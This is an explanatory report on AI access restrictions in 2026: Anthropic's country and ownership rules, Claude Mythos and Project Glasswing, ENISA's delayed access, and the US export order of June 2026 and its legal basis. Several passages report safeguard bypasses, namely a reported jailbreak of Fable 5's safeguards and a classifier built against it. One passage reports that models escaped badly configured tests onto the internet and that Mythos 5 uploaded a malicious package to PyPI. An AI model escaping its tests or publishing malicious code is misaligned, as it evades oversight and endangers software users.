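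Anthropic also worries about distillation, and the companies do accuse particular customers of it. In January 2025, soon after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. DeepSeek replied that September, in material published with its *Nature* paper, that it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's answers but that the web pages it collected contained many of them.

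In February 2026, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had together drawn more than 16 million exchanges from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of roughly 670 per account, no more than a busy programmer might need, which helps to explain why such accounts are hard to spot. Anthropic attributed some 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek. As a rough comparison, DeepSeek had used about 800,000 examples to pass R1's reasoning skills on to smaller models. By that measure, MiniMax's total is large, while DeepSeek's could have taught a model some particular skills but hardly explains its general ability. The News International's *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI* (2026) reports that in mid-June Anthropic also accused entities affiliated with Alibaba of a massive distillation campaign.

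Some distillation probably took place, since the technique is cheap and well known among developers. How much it helped is much less clear. Anthropic identified those responsible from its own logs, which outsiders cannot inspect, and the number of exchanges does not measure how much the rival model improved.

Preventing distillation is also a weaker reason to exclude whole countries than it appears, because Anthropic already forbids customers everywhere to train other models on Claude's answers without permission. The country rule mainly lets Anthropic refuse service in advance to companies that an American developer would struggle to sue afterwards.

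### How the companies check

Providers estimate a user's location from the IP address, a number that identifies an internet connection and that commercial databases match to a country. The match is approximate and applies to the connection rather than the person. OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* warns customers that they may lose access while travelling and may still see an unsupported-country error after they get home.

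OpenAI also blocks customers who pay with a method from an unsupported country. A payment card shows where its issuer is, which is usually where the customer lives, but recent emigrants often keep their old bank. Resellers cause another problem because the developer sees the reseller's account but not the reseller's customers. Since November 20, 2026, OpenAI has required services that pass users directly to its models to undergo a review and to investigate suspected violations.

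Identity checks are the most intrusive method. Anthropic began them in April 2026 and may ask for a government document and a selfie. Access from an unsupported region or unauthorised resale can trigger a check, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026). A privacy policy in force since July 8 allows these checks on the Free, Pro and Max plans but not on business subscriptions. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* suggests that Anthropic wanted them to bring back the two models Washington had restricted in June. That may have been one motive for the July policy, but the checks had started two months before those restrictions.

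Anthropic's rules on supported regions don't mention citizenship, but Russians living abroad say that Anthropic closed their accounts as soon as they uploaded a Russian passport. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) describes a man living on a four-year visa in New Zealand, a supported country, whose account was closed two days after Anthropic charged him for his subscription. Russians in Georgia and Armenia reported the same experience. A letter to one of them cited "a large number of signals" that broke the usage policy, but did not name any.

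These complaints don't prove that Anthropic has a hidden nationality rule. Anthropic may be asking for documents from people it already suspected for other reasons, and those who pass have little reason to post about it. Results also vary among Chinese citizens. Some passed and kept their accounts, while one user said he passed on October 31 but lost his account after a second check on November 12. Anthropic may be using passports as evidence of where people live, which would be hardest on those without a residence permit from another country. It has not published how many checks it has run or how many accounts it has closed. According to Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026), the company says verification serves security and compliance, but it has not responded to the complaints.

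Large companies with legal departments and foreign offices have had more success getting access than the man in New Zealand. *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, 2026) relays reports that Ant Group and ByteDance were still using Claude through indirect channels ten months after the ownership rule. Anthropic responded by stepping up detection, which is probably the only response available to it, but stricter detection will also catch more people who have broken no rule.

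### Are the rules protecting security or market share?

One of the dangers listed in Anthropic's announcement is that Chinese companies could use Claude to "compete globally" with American and allied ones, which gives critics some support. A company deserves some suspicion when it cites national security as its reason for refusing to supply its competitors' home market. In Anthropic's defence, the rule also cost it money. An executive told the *Financial Times* in September 2025 that the lost revenue would be in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, a substantial sum for the company at the time.

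Another objection is that exclusion sends customers to Chinese developers, as the discounts of June 2024 suggest. Anthropic responds by also calling for strong export controls, so that those developers lack the chips to catch up. The two policies depend on each other, because if chips get past the controls, refusing to sell access mostly strengthens Chinese competitors.

The appeal to democratic values fits the country list less well. Anthropic justifies the ownership rule by pointing to the behaviour of authoritarian states, yet it offers its services in Saudi Arabia and Turkmenistan, neither of which holds free elections. The list makes more sense as a judgement about which states are US rivals, combined with caution about sanctions and war zones.

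### When the obstacle is in Europe

European users have also often had to wait for AI products, in their case because of regulation. Google opened Bard to Americans and Britons in March 2023 but to the European Union only in July, after Ireland's data protection regulator complained that it lacked information about the product's effect on privacy. Anthropic's chatbot reached the EU in May 2024, ten months after its American launch. OpenAI released its video generator Sora in December 2024 and brought it to the EU, Britain and Switzerland at the end of February 2025. Google has said it would extend its Gemini app to more countries in a way "consistent with local regulations".

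Meta went beyond delaying releases and announced in July 2024 that it would withhold its coming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU because of "unpredictable" regulation. When it published the weights of Llama 3.2 that September, it gave people domiciled in the EU and companies with their principal place of business there no rights to the image-reading versions under the licence. Europeans could still use products that others had built on those versions. This term works much like Anthropic's ownership rule, since it excluded a French company's office in Texas but not an American company's office in Paris.

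The obstacles differ in who can remove them. Google was able to launch Bard in the EU after giving the Irish regulator more information and adding privacy controls, and the EU could in principle amend its laws if it decided that the protections didn't justify the delays. A Chinese-owned company in Munich can do nothing comparable to satisfy Anthropic except find a new owner.

Companies also have an interest in blaming regulation, since they can use each delay to argue for weaker rules. They seldom say which provision held a product back. Britain and Switzerland also had to wait for Sora, although neither is in the EU. For Bard, at least, the regulator's objection is on record.

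## Claude Mythos and Europe's wait for access

The best-known delay of 2026 resulted from Anthropic's decision to limit access to a model, not from European regulation. On April 7 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public anywhere, because it was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws. About 50 organisations, most of them American, got access. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had to wait until September for a Mythos model to test.

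### What Mythos Preview could do

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities in a few weeks of testing, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It found nearly all of them without human steering. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security and used in many firewalls, that let an attacker crash a machine by connecting to it. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video tool built into many other programs. Automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching the flaw. The model also combined several flaws in the core of Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's account into full control of the machine.

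The maintainers had fixed all of these flaws by the time Anthropic described them. For many other flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a written description. The hash reveals nothing about the flaw, but once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can check that it matches the hash.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, was among the first organisations outside the United States to examine Mythos. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level "capture the flag" tasks, which require breaking into a system and retrieving a hidden item. No model had solved any task at that level before April 2025. The institute also ran a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos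 Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model, averaged 16.

The simulated network had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute concluded only that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version finished the same simulation six times out of ten in May. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six could be luck. But the newer version also completed a second simulation, built around industrial equipment, that the April version had failed to complete, which is better evidence of progress.

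### Who got the model first

Anthropic gave access to Claude Mythos through Project Glasswing. The project's eleven outside launch partners all had their headquarters in the United States. They were Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services, the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom, the network and security firms Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the non-profit Linux Foundation, and the bank JPMorganChase. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them. It promised up to $100 million in free usage, and $4 million in donations to groups that maintain open-source software.

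Anthropic said it chose partners whose systems make up a very large share of what attackers everywhere can target. That criterion favours American companies even if nobody considers nationality, because they make most of the world's operating systems, browsers and cloud services. But it doesn't explain the inclusion of JPMorganChase. Other banks don't run on that bank's software, so a large European bank would have had much the same claim to a place. Anthropic also made a national argument in its announcement, saying that the United States and its allies must keep "a decisive lead" in AI.

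British financial institutions had also gained access by the end of May, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is finally giving the EU access to Mythos*, but no EU institution had.

### Washington's objection and the June expansion

At the end of April, Anthropic wanted to add about 70 organisations, for a total of roughly 120. The White House told the company that it opposed the plan, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*, which cites reports by Bloomberg and the *Wall Street Journal*. Officials were worried about misuse and feared that Anthropic had too little computing power to serve so many users without slowing down the government's use of the model, including by the National Security Agency.

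The worry about misuse had some basis. On the day of the April announcement, a few members of a private online forum got into Mythos without permission. The officials' other argument was that computing capacity was limited. If they were right, every hospital or foreign bank that joined was competing with American intelligence agencies for it. Anthropic rejected this argument, telling Axios that "compute is not a constraint" (*Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, 2026). The government was also divided about the company itself. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk earlier in the year, after the company refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the White House was looking for a way to bring Anthropic's models back into federal agencies.

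The White House's objection was informal, with no order or licence requirement. Five weeks later, Anthropic added about 150 organisations based in more than 15 countries to the programme, more than twice as many as the White House had opposed adding. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on June 2, Anthropic said the expansion followed weeks of close work with partners, the security industry and the US government, but did not mention the objection. Each new organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting the model. Anthropic estimated that for most of them, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people.

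Anthropic published no list of countries. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* lists fourteen that a person familiar with the matter named to the *Financial Times*. Seven are EU members (Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden), and the others are Switzerland, Canada, Japan, South Korea, India, Australia and New Zealand. The reports name none of the other 20 EU members. None of the fourteen is in Africa, Latin America or Southeast Asia. SecurityWeek's list of new members that identified themselves includes the British telecoms company BT and Japan's Hitachi, alongside American security firms such as Dragos and Tenable.

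By then the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity. The Next Web describes them all as zero-days that Mythos discovered by itself, a stronger claim than Anthropic made. Anthropic also said the slow part was now checking, reporting and fixing what the model found.

### ENISA's five months

The European Commission negotiated with Anthropic for access on behalf of ENISA, which advises EU institutions and member states on cybersecurity. They met four or five times in the weeks after the April announcement but made little progress. Euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several member states called for access after learning that Mythos had found flaws in software their banks and governments relied on. The central bank summoned the banks to discuss Mythos.

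In May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president, asking that ENISA get access to the model. The Parliament's internal market committee invited Anthropic to a public hearing, but the company declined, citing short notice, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

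The Commission could only ask, because it could not enforce the AI Act's rules for the most powerful general-purpose models until August 2. It is also uncertain how far the Act covers a model that its developer has not put on the European market.

Commission officials met Anthropic in San Francisco on May 29, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. Over the following weekend, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on June 1. A day later, SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited a *Financial Times* report that ENISA and NATO had received access. But ENISA had only been offered access at that point, and its spokesperson said the two sides were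 still agreeing the conditions.

Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* reports that the talks turned to how the European side would keep its access secure. heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos* says it was also unresolved how far Anthropic's own access to EU systems would extend when European bodies used the model. Anthropic had to trust ENISA not to let a dangerous tool escape. ENISA, meanwhile, had to consider that scanning government software with a hosted model would send the code to an American company, which could also see the list of weaknesses.

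The US export order of June 2026, which covered Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, came before ENISA had agreed terms for access. Anthropic told ENISA that access was no longer possible. Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos* reports that some existing members of Project Glasswing continued to use Mythos Preview, which the order did not name. Techzine infers that Anthropic was deciding organisation by organisation, on criteria it did not disclose. If ENISA had agreed terms in the first week of June, it might also have kept access to Mythos Preview, although the members known to have kept it were American.

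The US government lifted the restrictions on June 30. Anthropic restored Fable 5 to the general public but Mythos 5 only to approved American organisations, so ENISA waited another ten weeks. On September 10, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that the agency had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it (The New Indian Express, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, 2026). His confirmation came 156 days after Anthropic announced Mythos and 101 days after the news of the company's offer.

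By September Anthropic had released a newer version, Mythos 5.1, to a few organisations, not including ENISA. The British institute, a government tester that had early access to the first model, did not have the new version either, according to an insider cited in Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. ENISA is allowed to use Mythos 5 only for defence, and neither Anthropic nor the Commission has said which safeguards are active in ENISA's copy.

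The export order explains only part of the delay, because it was in force for less than a month of the 101 days. But Mythos 5 was slow to return to foreign users afterwards, which suggests that the US government's views still mattered. The Commission has not said whether political pressure or its new powers under the AI Act made a difference. Meanwhile, a further reason for outside testing emerged on September 9, when Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had reached the open internet during badly configured tests, and that Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software.

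### OpenAI's quicker offer

OpenAI was much faster. In May, a week after Anthropic declined the hearing in Parliament, it offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.5 for security work. George Osborne, a former British finance minister who led the talks for OpenAI, wrote to the Commission that the company had also started contacting member states. He said the aim was to make sure Europe's institutions, utilities and important infrastructure were properly defended, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. The Commission had the model before the end of the month, according to *EU has had productive meetings with Anthropic*, a summary by the news aggregator Ground News. In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with a warning about its hacking skills, and ENISA was testing it within about a week.

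The comparison is somewhat too favorable to OpenAI. Astra's developer was releasing it anyway, so giving it to ENISA required no exception, whereas Anthropic was keeping Mythos from nearly everyone. In May the British institute had also found the newer Mythos Preview stronger than GPT-5.5, so OpenAI was sharing a less sensitive model. OpenAI also had an obvious interest in looking helpful while European politicians were complaining about its main rival. Still, an American company was able to give an EU body a cybersecurity model in May, before any US export order prevented it, so Anthropic could probably have moved faster that spring.

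### Fable for the public, Mythos by application

In June Anthropic began to offer its most capable model in two forms. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* introduces Fable 5 as a Mythos-class model that the company had made safe for general use. Fable's safeguards block or limit its answers in risky areas, especially cybersecurity and biology. Mythos has looser safeguards, and only approved users can access it. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that the current versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, are the same underlying model.

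Any paying customer in a supported country can therefore have Fable review code or repair a known flaw. If the customer asks it to prove that a flaw is exploitable, the safeguards may intervene, even when the request is legitimate. Anthropic is blocking dangerous requests instead of whole countries. This approach depends on how well the safeguards distinguish defence from attack. In early June, Anthropic had said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had safeguards strong enough to release Mythos-level hacking capabilities to everyone.

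On August 21, Anthropic began letting business customers scan their own software with Mythos 5 through Claude Security, a product that returns a list of flaws and suggested repairs but doesn't let customers instruct the model directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access poses the greatest danger because it lets malicious users try to steer the model towards an attack. The company was also working with security firms to build Mythos into their products, again without giving users direct access.

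Direct access became much wider in October, when Anthropic added Mythos to its Cyber Verification Program. Applicants now choose among three tiers, all of which include Mythos 5.2. The table follows the rules in the December version of Anthropic's help page, *Cyber Verification Program*.

| Tier | Typical work | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malware, checking whether flaws are real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
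| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks on a company's systems | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None; the US government takes part in the review |

The help page contains no list of eligible countries and no requirement to be American. However, applicants need a paid Claude account or a linked cloud account, so Anthropic's ordinary rules on countries and ownership still determine who can apply. A bank's security team in Lisbon can apply for Defense Access, as can a freelance researcher there with a passport and a phone camera, but a bank in Addis Ababa cannot because Anthropic does not serve Ethiopia. A European grid operator can probably do most of its defensive work in the lowest tier. To stage the most dangerous kinds of test attack on its own network, it needs an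 approval that the US government has a say in.

Anthropic may still refuse an eligible applicant. According to the October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* page, the company weighed an applicant's legal environment, the risk that someone might divert the model's abilities to another use, and the risk that a government might compel access. It was also more cautious towards organisations that mainly serve armies, intelligence services or police. These criteria resemble the reasoning behind Anthropic's ownership rule, and they could count against applicants in supported countries too. The page also said the company was still working with the US government to make more organisations eligible, in the United States and abroad. The December version omits this entire passage.

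The price has also fallen. Once their free usage ran out, Mythos Preview cost Glasswing members $25 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $125 per million output tokens. Mythos 5.2 starts at $8 and $40, 68% less.

### The argument for a head start

Anthropic held Mythos back so that defenders could repair their software before attackers had a similar model. In June it expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and warned that some might release them without safeguards. Defenders need the extra time because they have to find and close every flaw, while an attacker needs only one. The independent software developer Simon Willison accepted this reasoning on the day of the announcement, as the title *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary* suggests (Willison, 2026).

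A head start helps defenders only if they fix flaws as fast as they find them. Otherwise they accumulate a long list of known, unrepaired flaws, which would be very valuable to anyone who stole it. Anthropic admitted that checking and fixing flaws had become the slow part. That is a serious weakness in the plan, and it explains why the company moved money and effort towards repairs during the summer.

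European officials had a different objection. Their banks, ministries and hospitals run much of the same software as American ones, so they faced the same danger. As The Next Web described the complaint in June, European agencies could not tell whether their own systems were affected as long as they lacked access.

Europeans can benefit from the model without having access to it, because software fixes are distributed internationally. When the maintainers of Linux fix a flaw, a hospital in Porto gets the same update as a hospital in Boston. For widely shared software, it matters more that the makers have the model than that the users do. This applies to operating systems and browsers, but much less to programs that a European bank wrote for itself or to mistakes in how a ministry set up its network, which no American company will look for. A published fix also shows attackers where the flaw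 was, so organisations that are slow to update are in more danger until they install it.

Another answer is that every additional user could leak the model. Suppose each organisation has a 1% chance of letting an intruder in, independently of the others. With 50 organisations, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. With 200 it is about 87%. The 1% is only an illustration, but the calculation shows why a developer would want to limit the number of organisations with access. On the same assumption, adding ENISA to the original 50 would have raised the risk by about 0.6 percentage points, the same as adding another company in California, so the calculation gives no reason to favour American organisations.

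Nationality matters more directly for the National Security Agency, which had the model in April and whose job includes spying on foreign communications. Europeans are safer when an American company finds and repairs a flaw, but less safe if an intelligence agency finds one and keeps it secret. The reports don't say what the agency used Mythos for and give no evidence of misuse, but a European government could hardly ignore the possibility.

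The case for a head start therefore supports giving early access to the organizations whose software the most people depend on, which is roughly the test Anthropic described in June. ENISA was not an obvious choice by that test, because few others run software that it maintains. Its claim to access rested on its role in independently checking the model's abilities and warning 27 governments. For the warnings, Anthropic and its partners could have sent ENISA the relevant findings without the model. This would have been less risky, because a leaked model could expose thousands of flaws rather than one. But warnings lose their value quickly, and by September 10 more than half of the six months that Anthropic gave as its shorter estimate had passed.

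## The US export order of June 2026

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which the company had released three days earlier. Anthropic could not tell which customers were foreign nationals, so it switched both models off for everyone. Commerce lifted the ban on June 30. In a client guide titled *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig described the ban as the first known use of US export law against a particular frontier model.

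### From launch to withdrawal

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to its customers. It also released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing. Within days the government learned that researchers at Amazon had reported a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so officials could not easily dismiss the report as an attack by a rival.

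The two sides disagree about what happened next. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI, said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model, and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow problem.

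Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday, June 12. It required Anthropic to obtain a licence to export, re-export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restriction was needed. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), whose authors represented a customer that sued over the order.

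Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. The older Mythos Preview also stayed available to at least some of the roughly 200 organisations that had it. The American security firms Dragos and Cisco confirmed that they still had access (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*). Britain's AI Security Institute, which was testing the new models, lost access to them.

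Technical staff from Anthropic met officials at the Commerce Department on June 15. On June 26 Lutnick allowed organisations named in an annex to a second letter to use Mythos 5 again, but not Fable 5. There were more than 100 of these organisations, all US companies or federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

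| Dates | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 to 12 | Any customer in a supported country | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| June 12 to 26 | No customers | No customers |
| June 26 to 30 | No customers | More than 100 approved US organisations, as Anthropic reconnected them |
| From July 1 | Any customer in a supported country | Approved US organisations, with foreign partners to follow |

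For a few days, Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, was available while Fable was not. This makes sense if officials worried mainly about who the users were, since Lutnick could name the users of Mythos but not those of Fable.

On June 30 Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, that the two models no longer needed a licence, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). In return, Anthropic had promised to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Commerce may reimpose the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick set no criteria for reimposing it and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

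Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company had trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, which blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The company also offered to give the government early access to models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, and to set aside computing power for government testing.

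### Why Americans lost access too

Lutnick's letter did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans, but the company did so because its records did not show which users the ban covered. IP addresses indicate location rather than nationality, so they could not identify a French student in Boston or an American on holiday in Paris. Anthropic had started asking some users for identity documents in April, but it could not check all its customers in one evening. Even a foreign passport would not have proved that the ban covered a user, because the export regulations do not count green card holders as "foreign persons".

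Serving a foreigner without a licence could be a crime, whereas shutting out an American only lost Anthropic revenue and goodwill. Even if the company had sorted its users with 99.9% accuracy, it would still have served 1,000 of every million foreign users.

Anthropic might have kept the models running for large American companies it knew well, but each company would have had to keep its foreign employees from using them. Lutnick removed this difficulty for approved organisations on June 26 by expressly including their foreign employees. He could do that for a hundred named organisations, but not for millions of individual subscribers.

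### Foreign staff and products built on the API

The ban also covered Anthropic's employees unless they were US citizens or permanent residents, so an engineer on a work visa could not lawfully use Fable 5 without a licence, even to help repair its safeguards. Rozenshtein warned that even a narrower control on the weights alone might bar some of the researchers needed to fix the problem, and would over time make it harder to recruit foreign talent. The letter of June 26 allowed Anthropic's foreign staff to use Mythos 5 but did not change the restrictions on Fable 5, although the two share an underlying model.

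Companies that had built products on Anthropic's API faced a wider version of the same problem, because they send their own customers' prompts to Anthropic, which may know nothing about those customers. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to look for indirect uses too, such as internal tools, sales platforms and automated agents that call a model without anyone logging in. Some software switches to the newest model automatically, so a company could have been using Fable 5 without choosing to. It is unclear whose nationality counts when a Canadian writes an automated job that runs on a server in Virginia and an American reads the result.

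Most companies could keep their products running by sending requests to Opus 4.8 instead, but a business in a regulated industry might first have to test the replacement or check what it had promised its clients about the model. Contracts commonly promise 99.9% availability, which allows about nine hours of downtime a year, and Fable was unavailable for more than 430 hours. The contracts still gave customers little help because, according to Spencer Fane, the suspension fell between the short outages that usually earn a credit and the long ones that let customers end the contract. Lutnick's letters gave these customers no notice and no part in the talks.

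### The provisions Lutnick cited

The order was an "is informed" letter, so it took effect without a published rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly for chips, normally to require licences for sales to particular customers in China. The article calls the breadth of the June letter unprecedented because it covered nearly everyone who was not American.

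Lutnick relied mainly on 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, a section of the export regulations covering items that might serve the military intelligence services of certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. Harvard Law Review finds this an odd basis for a ban on foreigners in general. A Canadian programmer, a German hospital and a Chinese intelligence officer are all foreign persons, but the section concerns only the officer. Lutnick also did not explain what military intelligence use he had in mind.

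Commerce could reply that it was worried about diversion, in which someone obtains access in a friendly country and passes it on. A ban limited to China would not stop a Chinese agency from using an account registered in Toronto. There is some evidence that officials thought this way, because Lutnick's letter of June 26 says that Commerce had assessed "diversion risks". But the agency could also use an American's account, so the risk of diversion supports checking who customers are and watching how they use the model. It gives little reason to treat Canadians as a group differently from Americans.

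The letter also cited 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. This provision fits better because it is not limited to a short list of hostile countries. But in a June 18 letter (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that they said § 4817 requires before a technology falls under it.

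S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, confirmed at a House hearing in July that there had been no interagency review and said that is-informed letters do not need one. That may be true of such letters in general, but it leaves open whether Commerce can use one to skip the steps in § 4817 while relying on the same section for its authority.

### Is an answer an export?

Even under the right provision, Commerce could require a licence only for an export, and Anthropic had not sent its models anywhere. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might have been trying to control.

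| What Commerce might control | Whom the control would affect | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Foreign employees of Anthropic who work with them | Ordinary users never receive the weights |
| Dangerous answers | Foreigners who receive such answers | Lutnick's letter named two models and no type of answer |
| Any use of the model | Every foreign user | An answer reveals little of the model that produced it |

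Of these, the control on answers is more promising than it first appears. The export regulations define "technology" to include information necessary for developing or using a controlled item, and some tools for cyberattacks are controlled items. If Fable sent a user in Moscow the technical information needed to build one, Anthropic would have sent technology to Russia in a fairly ordinary sense, even if the model itself had not moved. But this theory covers only answers that contain controlled technology, which an explanation of German tenancy law does not. Justifying a ban on all answers also requires arguing that Anthropic's safeguards could not block the dangerous ones.

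Commerce seems to have chosen the broadest theory, that any use of the model is an export. For foreigners inside the United States, this theory requires that letting them use Fable "releases" the model's technology or source code. Harvard Law Review recounts that BIS narrowed the meaning of "release" in 2016, explaining that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not one either, because it reveals nothing. Someone who chats with Fable sees neither its weights nor its code. If chatting is not a release, Commerce had no authority over foreigners within the United States.

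The comparison with object code, the machine-readable form of a program, supports Anthropic more strongly than it may seem. Someone who receives object code has a complete working copy, yet showing it to a foreigner in California is not a deemed export. A Fable user has no copy at all, and would need a very large number of answers to rebuild even part of the model by distillation. Commerce might object that the object code exemption exists for convenience, since offices could hardly function if foreign employees needed licences to open a spreadsheet, but that reason applies to chatbots as well.

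The comparison does not help Anthropic with users abroad, so for them it would have to rely on BIS's old opinions on cloud computing. BIS could probably revise those opinions more easily than the text of a regulation. The order was therefore more likely to survive as applied to a user in Moscow than to a Russian student in Chicago.

The regulations also exempt published software, which Harvard Law Review considers a plausible defense for Anthropic. That seems generous, since the public could use Fable but could not download or redistribute it. The exemption works better as a reply to Commerce. If giving people access to a model counts as transferring it, Anthropic had already transferred Fable to the general public, which looks a lot like publishing it. If it doesn't, there was no export to license. Commerce could still answer that published software must be free of limits on further distribution,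 while Anthropic's terms restrict what customers may do with the model.

Other laws would not have worked much better. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, but the emergency powers act that authorizes them exempts "informational materials". The Treasury also has no equivalent of the is-informed letter. BIS's classification for model weights, from the Diffusion Rule, was dormant and did not cover hosted access.

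Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible" on June 15, a day before Bloomberg published the letter. The later Harvard Law Review essay, written when § 744.22 could be considered, describes the legal backing as novel and uncertain. The essay's assessment is more convincing, at least for foreigners living in the United States. But Anthropic never tested the legal backing in court. It faced criminal penalties if it guessed wrong about the law, and it had filed confidentially for a stock market listing a few weeks earlier, so negotiating was much safer than suing.

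### The lawsuit of June 23

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued over the order on June 23. It had built its platform on Anthropic's models, and although the company is American, its developers include Canadians who work from Canada. It asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside and announced that it would also seek an injunction while the case was pending, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

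According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act. It also argued that Fable and its answers are informational materials. This argument was weaker than the one about release. It would matter mostly if the order rested on emergency powers, which exempt informational materials, but Lutnick had cited export control law, which has no such exemption.

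Legion dropped the case in July after access returned, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) reports. No court ruled on Commerce's legal theory, so Commerce can use it again, and the next company to receive such a letter will know no more about its legal position than Anthropic did. Because the government can withdraw an order within weeks, a future case may well also end before a judge rules on the theory.

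### The case for excluding foreigners

The government never set out its reasoning in full. From Lutnick's letters, Sacks's remarks and Kessler's testimony, one can reconstruct an argument with four premises:

1. The models would give attackers serious help that they could not easily get elsewhere.
2. Letting a foreigner use a model counts as exporting it.
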